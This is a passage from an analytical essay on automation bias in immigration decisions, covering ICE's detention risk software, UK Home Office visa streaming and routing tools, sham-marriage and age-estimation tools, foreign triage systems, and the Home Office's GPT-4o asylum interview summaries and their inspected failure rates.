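It is harder to say how much trust the earlier versions deserved, because DHS OIG found that ICE didn't evaluate how many people absconded after the software had recommended releasing them. Nobody can observe whether the people who were detained would have absconded if released, which is known as the selective labels problem. Without a measure of accuracy, nobody can show that officers relied on the software more than its accuracy justified.

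Obedience is a better explanation for the sudden fall in releases. Officers could have doubted every recommendation and still concluded that management wanted more detention. Supervisors also became more willing to overrule releases, which fits this explanation because an officer who expects to be overruled has little reason to write the justification for a release. After the change, officers also could no longer point to the software's advice if a person they released disappeared. A lenient recommendation seems to have protected the Kentucky judges whom Albright studied in much the same way.

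These officials had ignored the software's lenient advice for years, but they may not have been exercising independent judgment. Evans and Koulish found that during the national launch, ICE told supervisors they could override a recommendation based on existing local policy on detention and bond. Officials who rejected a recommendation to offer bond in 2013 may have been following their own office's policy.

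Officers may also have preferred detention, and ICE's changes may have brought the software closer to that preference. This would explain why officers rejected lenient advice so much more often than harsh advice, and why the changes to the scoring reduced disagreement. Koulish and Evans found that officers in New York began to depart from the software's recommendations in February 2017, four months before ICE changed it, and conclude that the officers' resistance led to the change. The timing is consistent with this, but the officers and the programmers could both have been responding to the new president.

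But a preference for detention can't explain the sudden fall in releases. Officers who preferred detention on 5 June had presumably preferred it the previous Friday, when they and their supervisors were still releasing about one person in ten. Most plausibly, that preference kept releases low throughout, and the new settings then cut them by about half, mainly by making a release harder to justify to a supervisor. Excessive trust in the software may have contributed, but the data can be explained without it.

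### A policy change inside the software

Hausman describes the new settings as a policy decision to detain more people, which ICE carried out by changing its software. He argues that agencies should make such changes public, like any other change of policy. If ICE had sent its officers a written order to stop recommending release, lawyers could have pointed out immediately that the regulations require a decision on each case. The software change kept the appearance of individual decisions, because officers still interviewed people and supervisors still reviewed the results.

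Evans and Koulish obtained the scoring rules and training materials only after making freedom of information requests and suing the government. The New York Civil Liberties Union also had to sue for data on ICE's New York office. That office released about 47% of people rated low risk between 2013 and June 2017, and 3% from then until September 2019, according to *Velesaca v. Wolf*, a page by The Bronx Defenders, whose lawyers worked with the union on the case that followed.

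The drop is much larger than Hausman's, partly because it covers only low-risk people in one office. It is also based on averages over several years, so it includes the effects of other changes, such as the officers' harsher decisions from February 2017. The two low-risk groups also differ. The union's lawyers say that the new settings rated many long-standing residents as high risk, so those still rated low risk had probably passed a stricter test, which makes their 3% release rate more striking. Nationally, too, ICE was detaining nearly everyone without bond by 2019, whatever their risk level, according to *Punishing with Impunity* (Koulish and Evans, 2021).

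The class action began in 2020, almost three years after the change. The union's complaint (NYCLU, 2020) alleged that the software could now only recommend detention or refer the case to a supervisor, who in New York would almost inevitably order detention. In March 2020, federal judge Hellerstein granted a preliminary injunction, which applies while a case continues, in *Velesaca v. Decker*. It required the New York office to end its practice of detaining nearly everyone and to assess each person individually within 48 hours of arrest. In NYCLU's *ICE Defied Court Orders, Maintained Secret No-Release Policy*, the detainees' lawyers later accused ICE of continuing to use the altered software.

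The parties settled in 2022, and ICE agreed to decide each case individually. In March 2025 the plaintiffs' lawyers returned to court and alleged that the New York office had broken the agreement. Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported* (2025) summarises their claim that between January 2024 and February 2025 the office released one person, offered bond to nobody and detained 99.8%. Most of that period fell before Trump returned to office. If the figures are right, banning blanket detention did not restore releases in New York, and restoring the software's old settings might not either while officers and supervisors prefer to detain.

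## UK visa ratings under inspection

Most of the evidence on British visit visas comes from government inspectors, who read files, watch case workers and question their managers. Inspectors have to judge from ordinary records and interviews whether a rating influences decisions, because they can't change the software and measure the result.

The Home Office began introducing its streaming tool in 2015. When Bolt first inspected it, in late 2016 and early 2017, the software used a series of yes-or-no questions to rate each application green, amber or red. Green meant low risk, with known points in the applicant's favour. Amber meant the evidence was thin or evenly balanced, and red meant the applicant's circumstances made a refusal more likely. The Home Office updated the tool with data on past abuse, such as breaches of visa conditions, and with feedback from case workers.

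The version in use from early 2018 added up scores instead. *An inspection of the Home Office’s Network Consolidation Programme* (Bolt, 2020) lists nationality, age, occupation, sponsor, travel history and reason for travel among the factors, along with a year's data on immigration offences by similar applicants.

Small changes to the tool could alter the ratings. Croydon staff told Bolt's inspectors that when one question temporarily disappeared, some applications that would normally have been green came out amber. Amber files needed more checks, so these applicants faced extra scrutiny although nothing about them had changed.

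### Two months of decisions in Croydon

Bolt obtained figures for Croydon's visit visa applications in January and February 2017. The numbers of grants and refusals below are calculated from his totals and percentages.

| Rating | Applications | Granted | Refused | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 13,560 | 13,066 | 494 | 3.64% |
| Amber | 3,662 | 2,969 | 693 | 18.92% |
| Red | 6,421 | 3,120 | 3,301 | 51.41% |
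| All | 23,643 | 19,155 | 4,488 | 18.98% |

Case workers refused red applications at 14 times the rate of green ones, but their decisions didn't always match the rating. About 3,600 decisions departed from it (3,120 red applications granted and 494 green ones refused). About 13,070 green grants and 3,300 red refusals agreed with it.

The table is equally consistent with automation bias and with independent case workers using a good tool, since they would refuse many people with weak finances or a poor immigration record whatever the colour. If case workers would have refused 6% of the green applications and 45% of the red ones without the colours, then the colours would have caused about 410 people to be refused visas and about 320 others to get them. The office's overall refusal rate would have risen by less than half a percentage point, so a manager who watched only that figure would probably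 not have noticed the effect.

The definition of red makes the table even harder to interpret. Red applications were those that seemed more likely to be refused, so a high refusal rate among them shows at most that the tool could predict case workers' decisions. It doesn't show that the people they refused would have overstayed.

Neither explanation fits Croydon's settlement decisions well. These concern people who want to live in Britain, mostly with a spouse or other family. In the same two months, case workers granted 72% of red settlement applications but only 62.5% of amber ones. Bolt doesn't give the number of applications, so the difference may be chance. It may also mean that the colours had little to do with the documents that decide a settlement case.

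### Managers checked only the disagreements

Case workers at Croydon could refuse a visa application rated red without asking anyone, but needed a manager's approval to grant it. The manager could approve it orally, but then had to record a justification on the system. A manager also had to review any refusal of an application rated green.

No such rule covered decisions that agreed with the rating. Some of the 3,300 red refusals would have gone to a manager for another reason, such as suspected deception. Managers were also supposed to sample other decisions at random, but those in Croydon told Bolt's inspectors they had been unable to do any of this sampling.

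The managers had little time for each departure from the rating. The office had five managers in post instead of the agreed eight, and the 3,600 departures came to about 18 per manager per working day.

Automation bias makes case workers agree with the tool's mistakes, so those errors end up among the decisions that managers didn't have to check. If a case worker refused Nadia because of a wrong red rating, the refusal would look routine. So would a visa granted by a case worker who missed a forged bank statement in a green file. Checking disagreements first still makes some sense, because when a case worker and the tool disagree, at least one of them is probably wrong.

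Checking even a random 1% of the green grants and red refusals would have helped. That would have been about 164 files over the two months, or less than one per manager per day.

The approval rule also made it slightly harder to grant a red application than to refuse it. In Allegheny's child protection hotline, the clearest sign of automation bias appeared where staff needed a supervisor's approval to disagree with the software. The same could have happened in Croydon, but if case workers there followed the rules, they sought approval to grant red applications about 3,120 times in two months. The rule can't have deterred them much in most cases, though it may have mattered when they were undecided.

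Bolt thought that referring higher-risk cases to a manager seemed to prevent errors, but that many of the reviews looked superficial. In eight files with particularly poor records, the manager had written that the records were satisfactory.

### Six minutes for green and 18 for red

The colour also determined how much time an application got. These were the daily targets for visit visas, with the minutes each target allows per application in a seven-and-a-half-hour working day.

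| Rating | Croydon, files a day | Minutes per file | Istanbul, files a day | Minutes per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super green | Not used | – | 100 | 4.5 |
| Green | 75 | 6 | 70 | 6.4 |
| Amber | 35 | 12.9 | 35 | 12.9 |
| Red | 25 | 18 | 30 | 15 |

At these speeds, the red applications in the Croydon table would have taken 47% of case workers' time, although they were only 27% of the total. Case workers therefore had more time on a red file, both to be convinced by an honest applicant and to find something wrong if they were suspicious. They had only six minutes for a green file, which left little time to notice a problem the software had missed.

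Actual workloads could be heavier. The reported average in Istanbul in autumn 2016 was 137 decisions per case worker per day, or just over three minutes per decision. Senior managers told Bolt's inspectors that they had borrowed staff from elsewhere and that some people may have worked longer days, so the true time per decision was probably somewhat longer.

### Ratings as reasons

Managers in both offices told inspectors that the rating was only an indicator of risk and that the tool was still being developed. But when inspectors disputed some decisions in the files they sampled, managers appeared to use the rating to justify those decisions.

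In one example, a case worker granted a visa based on a sponsor whom they had wrongly recorded as a British citizen. The Home Office accepted that the recorded justification was inaccurate but maintained that the decision was correct, and pointed out that the tool had rated the application low risk. This suggests that the Home Office treated the rating as evidence about the applicant, when it was supposed to guide how closely case workers examined the application. It doesn't prove that the rating influenced the original case worker, since people often look for extra reasons when someone challenges a decision.

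Croydon's case workers had used the same template to explain 13 of the 40 visit visa grants that inspectors sampled. It included the colour rating and a statement that the case worker was satisfied with the evidence, but no facts about the applicant. In one amber case, it also recorded extra checks that nobody had carried out. The Home Office's guidance was that staff should not keep copies of supporting documents for grants rated green, so a manager who wanted to review one later would often have had only the application form and a note like this.

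Inspectors also sampled 99 visit visa refusals at the two offices and disputed 16. When Bolt wrote his report, the Home Office had reconsidered nine of these and reversed six. Bolt doesn't break the disputed refusals down by colour, which would have been a first step towards finding out whether mistakes were related to the ratings.

One of the applicants was a delivery driver in Israel whose employer, a large soft drinks company, was taking 700 employees and relatives to Britain as a bonus. The company had confirmed his account to the Home Office, but the case worker refused him anyway, partly because he hadn't shown that his employer could afford the trip. The Home Office reversed the refusal after inspectors objected, but the group had already travelled. The employer later declined to pay for a separate trip, and the Home Office refused the driver again. Confirmation bias or haste could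 explain why the case worker disregarded such strong evidence.

### The 2020 report on red and green

Bolt's later inspection, which ended in August 2019, was more reassuring. His inspectors interviewed staff, watched them work and looked at grant rates, and were confident that case workers did not refuse red applications automatically. Croydon was granting 55% of red visit applications from Africa at the time. Bolt himself watched a case worker grant two linked red applications after checking the applicants' jobs, income and reasons for travel.

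This is good evidence that a red rating did not always lead to refusal, but the 2017 figures had already shown that. Case workers are also likely to be especially careful when the chief inspector is watching. The rating could still have tipped the decision in doubtful cases.

Bolt was less confident about green applications. Croydon was granting 99.5% of them, and he was not sure that case workers were judging each one on its merits. The daily target for green visit applications had fallen from 75 to 54, which allowed about eight minutes each. At that rate, a case worker who handled only green files would refuse about one every four days. The grant rate may have been so high because the tool had become very good at finding straightforward applications, or because case workers had stopped looking for problems.

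The Home Office's own reviews tended to treat disagreement between staff and the tool as a fault in the tool. According to its guidance, few green applications would be refused if staff were refining and using the tool properly. In an internal review of Indian applications in 2018, the Home Office found that case workers had granted 65% of the red ones and concluded that the criteria "could be tighter". Tighter criteria might have spared some applicants an undeserved red rating. But, as with ICE's changes to its detention software, closer agreement between staff and the tool wouldn't have shown that either was right.

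The same guidance warned managers not to set expected grant rates for each colour, because this could cause unconscious bias. It did allow local "tolerance levels", so that managers could spot unusual results. A case worker who knew about such a level might easily have taken it for a target.

Some case workers complained that the Home Office relied too much on the tool to identify risks and that their job was being "dumbed down". Managers replied that the tool highlighted only known risks and that case workers still had to weigh all the evidence. Staff who resent such a tool may still follow its ratings when they are short of time.

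In 2017 Bolt recommended that the Home Office address the risk of confirmation bias in grants to applicants rated green. In his 2020 report, he called for an auditable system of review covering all three ratings. This would have included decisions that agreed with the rating, which managers had not been required to check. He also asked the Home Office to publish a plain explanation of how the tool worked.

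### The legal challenge and the tool's withdrawal

In early 2020 the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a British campaign group, and the digital rights group Foxglove took legal action against the Home Office over the streaming tool. According to Neal, they argued that the tool discriminated unlawfully on grounds of race and contained feedback loops that could lead to further discriminatory decisions. The Home Office suspended the tool on 6 August 2020 as part of its response to the case.

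The withdrawal doesn't prove either claim, but the second claim was plausible. The Home Office's guidance for the 2018 version listed grant rates and previous refusals among the "building blocks" of streaming. If these factors affected the ratings, earlier refusals could lead to new ones.

The suspension did not provide a natural experiment like the one in US immigration detention, even though the colours disappeared on a known date. Pandemic travel restrictions had greatly reduced the number of applications, so there were fewer decisions to compare. The Home Office also introduced a replacement on the same day, so a comparison would have measured the switch between tools, not the effect of removing ratings altogether.

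At first, staff checked by hand whether each applicant had enough of the four favourable attributes. In October 2021 the Home Office brought back a list of nationalities that could face closer scrutiny. A month later it partly automated the process and named it the Complexity Application Routing Solution (CARS). This is the tool that would send Nadia's file to the senior grade.

By the end of 2022, CARS had 41 risk profiles that classified applications as complex, and 21 nationalities featured in its profiles. Neal's inspectors found that none of the 41 relied on nationality alone. But 13 profiles were overdue for review by an average of about 47 weeks, so some applicants may have faced closer scrutiny for a risk that no longer existed.

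### Files with no sign of influence

Neal's inspectors examined 100 applications that had arrived on 1 November 2022. In 81, they were completely satisfied that there was no evidence of the routing influencing the decision. In the other 19, the case worker had written that they had taken the routing into account. Staff said this was a standard note that only recorded whether the case was complex. The Home Office said it needed the note to show that staff of the right grade had decided the application. The inspectors still thought the wording conflicted with the guidance on confirmation bias.

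These percentages are very weak evidence about automation bias. Staff may have used the note as a formality even when the routing didn't influence them, and a label can sway a case worker who never mentions it.

Case workers told the inspectors that they ignored the routing or didn't trust it. One said that looking up the reasons for it was a waste of time. Some of this distrust was justified, because the staff who entered applications often made mistakes when typing in details such as income. These staff had targets of 50 applications a day in Liverpool and 70 in Croydon, and one admitted looking for trigger words instead of reading the information. The inspectors found that CARS had routed 96 of the 100 sampled applications correctly, but only in the sense that it had followed its own rules.

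The inspectors also observed case workers on the job, and those deciding complex applications didn't appear to consider the routing. This is somewhat better evidence than the case workers' own accounts, though they knew the inspectors were watching.

Case workers usually know how a file was routed even if they never check, because the routing determines which grade receives it. Some junior staff also told inspectors that they used their knowledge of the risk profiles to decide which files to pass to the senior grade. One said their instinct was to pass on an application if it matched about three indicators.

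Managers disagreed about how much case workers should know. One said that the routing doesn't dictate the outcome. Others wanted case workers to see why a profile had picked out an application, because they might otherwise make the wrong decision. That argument is reasonable if the profile contains useful information, but it means that the information is meant to influence the decision.

Another manager preferred CARS because under the old streaming tool "red was refuse and green was issue". Case workers in fact granted about half of the red visit applications, but the remark may fairly describe what staff thought managers expected. If so, it supports Bolt's 2017 concern more than anything the Home Office said at the time, though the manager was also defending the new tool by criticising the old one.

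### Targets and one-sided checks

The stronger evidence against CARS concerns how the Home Office organised the work around it. Junior case workers can't refuse a visa, so they have to re-route doubtful applications to the senior grade. Neal's inspectors found that re-routed applications did not count towards the junior workers' daily target.

Of the applications that arrived on 1 November 2022 and started as non-complex, junior staff re-routed 529 (about 15%) and left 3,091 as non-complex. This is a good sign that they weren't simply granting every application the tool rated non-complex.

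But re-routing files left staff less time for each one. At that rate, someone with a target of 45 decisions would have to open about 53 files to meet it, which cuts the average time per file from 10 minutes to 8.5. The easiest way to save time is to grant a doubtful application. Junior staff in Liverpool also received no feedback on whether the files they re-routed had really been complex, so they couldn't learn which doubts justified re-routing a file.

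For some applicants who matched a risk profile, the process favoured refusal. Published policy required the office to consider the checks set out in the profile, such as verifying documents, before a case worker decided. One manager told inspectors that for a particular nationality this had created too much work, so the files went to a case worker first and were sent for checks only if the case worker wanted to grant the visa. The manager said a senior Home Office manager had approved this departure from the policy.

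Checking only the likely grants saves time, and the checks do catch fraud. Croydon's checking team found 80 to 100 forgeries in one week among the applications sent to it. But a check can then turn a grant into a refusal and never the reverse. Suppose case workers want to grant 60 of 100 applications and refuse 40. Checks on the 60 reveal six forgeries, so refusals rise to 46. Suppose checks on the other 40 would have shown that ten applicants' doubtful-looking documents were genuine. Checking everyone would then have left 36 refusals. Without those checks, the ten are refused visas even if the case worker has no bias.

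This was one manager's account of how one office treated one nationality, so it can't show how common the practice was. A similar idea had come up during the earlier inspection, when a senior manager told Bolt's inspectors that document verification teams were moving away from checking cases that staff were going to refuse anyway.

One-sided checks may also affect later applicants. The Home Office's list of nationalities for closer scrutiny draws partly on refusals for deception, so finding forgeries among nationalities already on the list can help to keep those nationalities on it.

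Staff had also created their own informal ratings. One office kept a digital notebook of warning signs, which Neal's inspectors considered to be in effect risk profiles, but without the equality assessment that the official profiles had. One office required case workers to refer first-time travellers from Africa to a senior colleague, although Home Office policy did not. In another case, the staff who distributed the work sent applications from certain visa centres to the senior grade even when the result was non-complex. Removing or improving the official tool wouldn't have changed any of these practices.

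The rules for checking decisions now required managers or experienced colleagues to review 10% of both complex and non-complex decisions, which was closer to the system Bolt had asked for. In practice, the number of reviews depended on how many staff were available. Sixteen of the 100 sampled applications had been reviewed, and the inspectors had concerns about the quality of two of those reviews.

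Neal's findings describe CARS as it worked in January 2023. Managers were considering nine additional favourable attributes and wanted to be "bolder" with the tool, which was likely to increase the number of non-complex applications. The Home Office's 2023 instructions use more attributes than the original four. If more applications now go to junior staff, more people will get a quick decision, but any problem the software misses will also be more likely to reach someone who has about ten minutes to find it and gets no credit for passing the application on.

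## Asylum, residence and visa tools known from documents and officials' accounts

Immigration authorities use many tools whose effect on decisions no public study has measured. Outsiders know about these tools mostly from training manuals and internal papers that campaigners obtained under freedom of information law, from ministers' answers and from press reports. A manual can show that one choice takes a case worker longer than another, but not how often case workers make the slower choice or whether they are right when they do.

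Officials' accounts have a similar limit. After the Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation, criticised the Home Office's tools in October 2026, the Home Office replied that trained specialists make asylum decisions and that AI doesn't replace them, according to UA.News' *ORG says AI is being secretly used by the UK Home Office*. That may well be true, but it doesn't show whether the specialists ever disagree with the software.

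### IPIC and its recommendations

The British enforcement tool IPIC picks out people for an immigration decision or enforcement action and recommends what to do about them. The Home Office told Britain's information regulator, the ICO, that IPIC belongs to its Business Rules programme. The programme's name is weak evidence that the tool applies written rules rather than a trained model.

The fullest account of IPIC's design is *Automating the hostile environment*, which the campaign group Privacy International published in October 2024 after a year of freedom of information requests and a complaint to the regulator. Training materials that the Home Office disclosed mention recommendations on returns (removals from Britain), on the conditions of immigration bail, and on the EU Settlement Scheme, which gives residence rights to EU citizens who lived in Britain before Brexit. IPIC uses records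 of detention, health and vulnerability, and data from the GPS tags that some people on immigration bail have to wear.

An official accepts or rejects the recommendation, and has to give an explanation only when rejecting it. Officials also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. Privacy International argues that these features push officials towards accepting recommendations, especially when they have targets and a backlog.

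The argument is sound but limited. If an official handles 60 recommendations in a seven-and-a-half-hour day and an explanation takes five minutes to write, rejecting one recommendation in ten would take an extra half hour a day, the time needed for four other cases. Nobody has published the real figures, but rejecting recommendations would make it harder for officials to meet any target that ignores the extra writing.

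Officials have less time to correct a mistake if they accepted a bad recommendation than if they rejected a good one. The time limits may differ so that a manager can review rejections, but the reason is unclear.

But requiring written reasons doesn't always make officials follow the software. US immigration officers had to give reasons too, and officials still rejected most of their software's recommendations to offer bond. IPIC's explanation box probably has the most influence on undecided officials. The box is weak evidence that officials with a firm opinion defer to the tool.

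The extra work of rejecting a recommendation can also help a person on bail, because it discourages officials from keeping strict conditions when IPIC recommends looser ones. The Home Office has not disclosed exactly which actions the tool can recommend, so outsiders can't tell whether its design favours harsh decisions or only quick ones.

Officials may miss errors in the records behind an IPIC recommendation. Privacy International points to thousands of cases in which Home Office records listed people with the wrong name, photograph or immigration status. If IPIC recommends action against someone because a record wrongly shows that their permission to stay has expired, the recommendation will look correct to an official who checks it against the same record. The official would need another source, such as the person's own papers, to catch the mistake. Privacy International doesn't document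 a case in which such an error led to a wrong decision through IPIC, so this risk is inferred from how the tool works.

IPIC can also affect people about whom it makes no recommendation. An official working through a prioritised list may not reach someone whose case the software left near the bottom, even if that person urgently needs a decision. The override rate would not capture this effect, because the official has no recommendation to reject.

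### A red or green light for couples

The Home Office also uses software to look for sham marriages, which people enter to gain an immigration advantage rather than to live as a couple. When certain couples that include a foreign national give notice of their wedding, registrars refer them to the Home Office. *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026) describes how the tool then gives each couple a red or green light. The study, written for the Open Rights Group, relies on interviews with experts, existing research and disclosed Home Office documents.

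A red light points officials towards an investigation, which can mean interviews and a longer wait. The Home Office can extend the notice period from 28 days to 70. As in child protection, though, a false alarm leads officials to collect more evidence, and the couple can show that their relationship is genuine.

The interview protects the couple only if the interviewer keeps an open mind. In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 couples are planning sham marriages. The tool gives a red light to 40 of those 50 and to 95 of the 950 genuine couples. Only 40 of the 135 couples with a red light, about 30%, are planning a sham marriage, so an interviewer who takes red to mean "probably fake" starts out wrong about most of them.

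Now suppose that interviewers recognise all 40 sham couples but wrongly disbelieve some of the 95 genuine ones. They disbelieve 5 if they don't know the colour and 14 if they do, because they then treat forgotten birthdays and nervous answers as signs of deceit. The office would record 45 shams among the red couples in the first case and 54 in the second. If it judged the tool by these findings, the tool's success rate would appear to rise from 33% to 40%, only because knowing the colour had biased the interviewers.

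The ten sham couples rated green would probably marry without an investigation, and the office would have no record that the tool had missed them. It could look for such misses by investigating a random sample of green couples, with interviewers who don't know the colours. Without such a check, neither a high success rate among red couples nor a low number of known misses shows that the tool works.

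The public evidence covers the tool's output and purpose, but not what share of red lights officials disregard or how hard it is for them to do so. A red light may do little harm if an official can close the case with a click. But if closing it requires a manager's approval, investigating the couple could be easier, even when the official has no doubts about them.

### Estimating age from a face

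Britain plans to introduce facial age estimation in 2027 to help classify asylum seekers as adults or children. Many arrive without documents that prove their age. If officials wrongly classify a child as an adult, the child can end up in accommodation or detention with adult strangers. The opposite error may place an adult among children.

In 2025, the minister responsible for asylum presented facial age estimation as a cost-effective method that the Home Office would begin testing. Human Rights Watch called the plan "cruel and unconscionable", according to *Rights group says facial age estimation cannot account for children* from the Electronic Immigration Network (EIN), a British news and information service on immigration law. Human Rights Watch objected that nobody had properly and independently tested such tools in real conditions, and that the tools can't account for children whom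 trauma and violence have aged prematurely.

That last objection is stronger than a general complaint about inaccuracy, because premature ageing consistently pushes the estimate upwards, whereas ordinary errors go both ways. Suppose the software's estimates are right on average, with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of three years. Of 100 asylum seekers who have just turned 16, it would classify about 25 as 18 or over. If hardship had made them all look two years older, it would classify about 50 as 18 or over.

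The Home Office could treat people as adults only if their estimated age was at least 21. In the same example, the number of misclassified 16-year-olds would fall to about 5 without premature ageing and 16 with it, but about 25 of every 100 people aged 23 would be estimated to be under 21. Choosing the threshold means deciding which mistake is worse. A case worker who sees only the word "adult" can't know how the threshold was chosen or how close the estimate was to it.

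An official who meets the asylum seeker may do little to catch this kind of error, because the official's impression and the software's estimate are based on the same face. If the software estimates that a 16-year-old is 20, the official probably thinks they look about 20 too. An official who forms an impression and becomes more certain after seeing "adult" on the screen is counting the face twice, much as Nadia's case worker could count her bank statement twice. A school record or a social worker's observations over several weeks would add separate information.

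This does not show that officials do better alone. Their guesses from appearance are also uncertain, and those guesses have no published margin of error. A fair test would compare officials with and without the software on people whose ages are known, including people who have lived through war or a dangerous journey. The ages of people in this last group are the hardest to establish, so developers may be tempted to test on volunteers with passports and easier lives. A good result on those volunteers would not answer Human Rights Watch's objection.

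### Visa and residence tools abroad

Canada has gone further than most countries in requiring its government to describe such tools. *Automated Recommendation Making Tools in Immigration Systems* (2024), which compares Britain and Canada, covers the Canadian Directive on Automated Decision-Making and the algorithmic impact assessments that the immigration department prepares under it. For each assessment, the department itself fills in a questionnaire about a system's purpose, data and risks. The answers can show what the designers intended, but they don't measure what officers do.

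Canada's triage system for visitor visas sorts applications by complexity. For routine ones, it can approve the applicant's eligibility automatically, so an officer only has to check for security or criminal grounds for refusal. Officers assess all other applications in full, and the system doesn't refuse anyone.

This protects applicants from an automated refusal, but the triage can still affect people whose files don't qualify as routine. Hiding the category from officers would prevent the label from anchoring them, yet they could often work it out. If easy files arrive with eligibility already approved, officers can infer that a file without that approval wasn't classed as easy. An officer might reasonably conclude only that the file needs reading, or might start looking for whatever kept it out of the easy category.

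The system's designers also used officers' past decisions to develop its rules. If officers once approved applicants from one group more readily than equally good applicants from another, the first group may now get more automatic approvals. This old preference can survive even if the system itself never refuses anyone. The second group would wait longer and face more questions, and a few of its members would probably be refused.

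The Dutch foreign ministry used software to profile applicants for short-stay visas. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, and the newspaper *NRC* reported in 2023 that the software calculated a risk score from characteristics such as nationality, age and sex, and that applications with high scores went to an "intensive" track with more checks. The ministry maintained that staff made the decisions and that the profiling did not discriminate.

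Staff can infer something about the score from the track alone. As with the red and green files in Croydon, a higher refusal rate on the intensive track wouldn't prove that the score had biased staff. Testing for bias would require sending some similar applications down different tracks at random. The journalists' documents could show that the ministry used nationality in the profile, but not how many people it would have admitted without a profile.

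US Citizenship and Immigration Services, which decides applications for residence permits and citizenship, uses a screening system called ATLAS. The system compares applicants' details with government databases and flags possible signs of fraud or security concerns. According to the agency's published privacy documents, a specialist officer reviews a flag before anyone acts on it. If the specialist dismisses the flag, for example because it matched a different person of the same name, the officer who decides the application may not see it.

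This arrangement should reduce the number of false alarms that influence decisions, since the specialist's job is to examine them. It also creates a new risk of double counting. If a specialist confirms only that the database match is technically correct and passes it on, the deciding officer may read this as two warnings, one from the software and one from a fraud expert, when both come from the same database entry. How often that happens depends on what the specialist writes and how much time the specialist and the officer have, which a diagram of the process doesn't show.

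### Summaries without a score

Software can also influence an asylum decision without rating anyone. The Home Office uses two tools built on OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. One summarises asylum interview transcripts, and the other answers case workers' questions about country policy. The policy search was in full use by July 2025 and the interview summaries followed in April 2026, according to Open Rights Group's *Digital Privacy*.

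When the Home Office announced the expansion after a pilot, it said the tools would help case workers make "swifter decisions", according to EIN's *Home Office to expand AI use in asylum decision-making*. The tools save time to the extent that case workers read less of the original material, but reading less also creates the risk of automation bias.

In an invented example, a claimant named Samuel says in his interview that police came to his house twice. In March they were looking for his brother, and in May they asked for Samuel by name. A summary might report only that police visited his home while looking for his brother. This would be true, but it would omit the May visit, which matters most to whether Samuel is in danger. The case worker could then refuse him for having no personal reason to fear the police.

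A case worker can see from a red label that the software has made a judgement. In Samuel's summary, the judgement about what matters is hidden in the choice of facts, and there is no recommendation to override. The only way to notice an error in that choice is to go back and read the transcript, which the tool was supposed to make unnecessary.

EIN's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that the Home Office found 9% of the interview summaries in the 2025 pilot to be inaccurate or incomplete, and removed them from the trial. Removing them was sensible in a live asylum system, but it meant the trial couldn't show much about how case workers respond to bad summaries, which is where automation bias would appear. Figures on speed or satisfaction from the remaining 91% would reflect only the tool's better summaries.

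*Automating the Hostile Environment* (Open Rights Group, 2026) reports that 23% of case workers asked in the pilot lacked full confidence in the tools' output. This may be a better sign than it looks, because nobody should have full confidence in summaries when about one in eleven is faulty. The larger concern is how many of the other 77% checked the transcripts anyway, which can't be known from a survey of opinions. People's opinion of a tool can differ from how they use it, as with Skitka's students, who underestimated their computer's accuracy and still followed its wrong instructions.

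After the wider launch, Home Office specialists sampled 203 summaries between April and July 2026. In a first assessment, 22% (about 45) failed. The specialists examined 56 at a second stage, and 30 of those failed. The Open Rights Group treats the results as failure rates of 22% and 15% of the whole sample and points out that both are well above the pilot's 9%.

It also says that the procedure for failing a summary was unclear, which makes the true failure rate hard to determine. If the second stage rechecked summaries that had already failed or looked doubtful, and only its result counted, 30 of the 203 were unfit, or 15%. If all 30 were new failures among summaries that had passed the first stage, the total would be about 75, or 37%. The comparison with the pilot is also uncertain, because the specialists may have applied a stricter standard than the pilot's reviewers.

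The Open Rights Group also criticises the size of the sample, which it estimates at 0.3% of the cases processed in those months. This criticism mixes up measuring the failure rate with catching errors in individual cases. If the Home Office chose the 203 summaries at random, they are enough to estimate a failure rate of 22% to within about six percentage points, however many thousands of cases there were. For claimants outside the sample, though, the only check on the summary is a case worker who may be relying on it to avoid rereading the interview.

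The specialists checked only the tool's writing. Even a reliable failure rate for summaries would not show how often they lead to wrong decisions, because some faults are trivial, some case workers will catch the serious ones, and some claims would succeed or fail on other evidence. To measure the effect on decisions, researchers would need to give case workers the same interviews with a sound summary, a faulty one or none, and compare what they decide.

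Less information is available about the policy search tool. EIN reports that the tool has no equivalent continuing quality control and that Anna Turley, the minister for border security and asylum, confirmed in August 2026 that testing had ended. An error in this tool could affect more claimants than an error in an interview summary. If its answer omits an exception in the guidance on a country, several case workers who ask the same question may get the same incomplete answer and apply it to different claimants. Because their decisions would agree, the shared error could be mistaken for consistency.

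Past test results may also go out of date. Open Rights Group notes that Microsoft, whose Azure service hosts the model, regularly replaces model versions, and that the output can also change when the Home Office changes the model's instructions. A case worker who learned in April that the summaries were unreliable on dates but reliable on names could be checking for the wrong mistakes by autumn.

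The group also cites research on selective adherence. With an interview summary, a case worker who doubts a claimant would reopen the transcript when the summary makes the claim look strong, but not when it reports a contradiction. Mistakes that hurt the claimant would then go uncorrected more often than mistakes that help, even if the software made equal numbers of both. A sympathetic case worker would more often miss the mistakes that help.

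Ministers' claims about speed are also in doubt. The Open Rights Group calculated that the monthly number of initial asylum decisions since April 2026 was about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and that the average wait between interview and decision was 29% longer. These figures make it hard to argue that the tools have visibly sped up the system, but they don't show that the summaries slowed decisions, since staffing, policy and the mix of claims can all change within a year. The Home Office says it evaluates the tools regularly and plans to publish updated results.

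Software can influence how case workers read a claim even when it isn't an official tool. A 2026 inspection of British asylum casework found improper use of chatbots. The Home Office can sample the summaries its own system produces, but text copied from an outside chatbot may leave no trace in the file. A manager reviewing the decision would then see only the reasons given under the case worker's name.

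## Why a score makes the decision harder to see and challenge

Suppose Nadia's case worker refuses her. In the refusal letter, the case worker writes that she hasn't explained several cash deposits and that she may not leave Britain after her visit. Nadia suspects that software had something to do with it, but there are four things she may not know:

- whether the software gave her application a score
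- what the score was
- how the software computed it
- how much it influenced the case worker

If the Home Office kept the records, it could tell Nadia whether she had a score, what it was and how the software calculated it. But even if she learned that a false phone match had sent her file to the senior grade, she wouldn't know whether the same case worker would have granted the visa without the match.

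The case worker may not know whether the rating influenced the decision either, because they may misremember how they decided, as the pilots in Mosier's study did. The written reasons don't show whether it did, because the case worker could have cited the deposits with or without the rating.

A refusal by software alone would be easier to test. An expert could correct the phone number, run the software again and see whether the refusal turned into a grant. When a case worker decides, a second run shows only whether the label changes, not whether the case worker would have decided differently. The score also adds something Nadia can't see. If a case worker had decided without any software, she would have known most of the evidence, because she supplied it.

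### What a refusal letter can reveal

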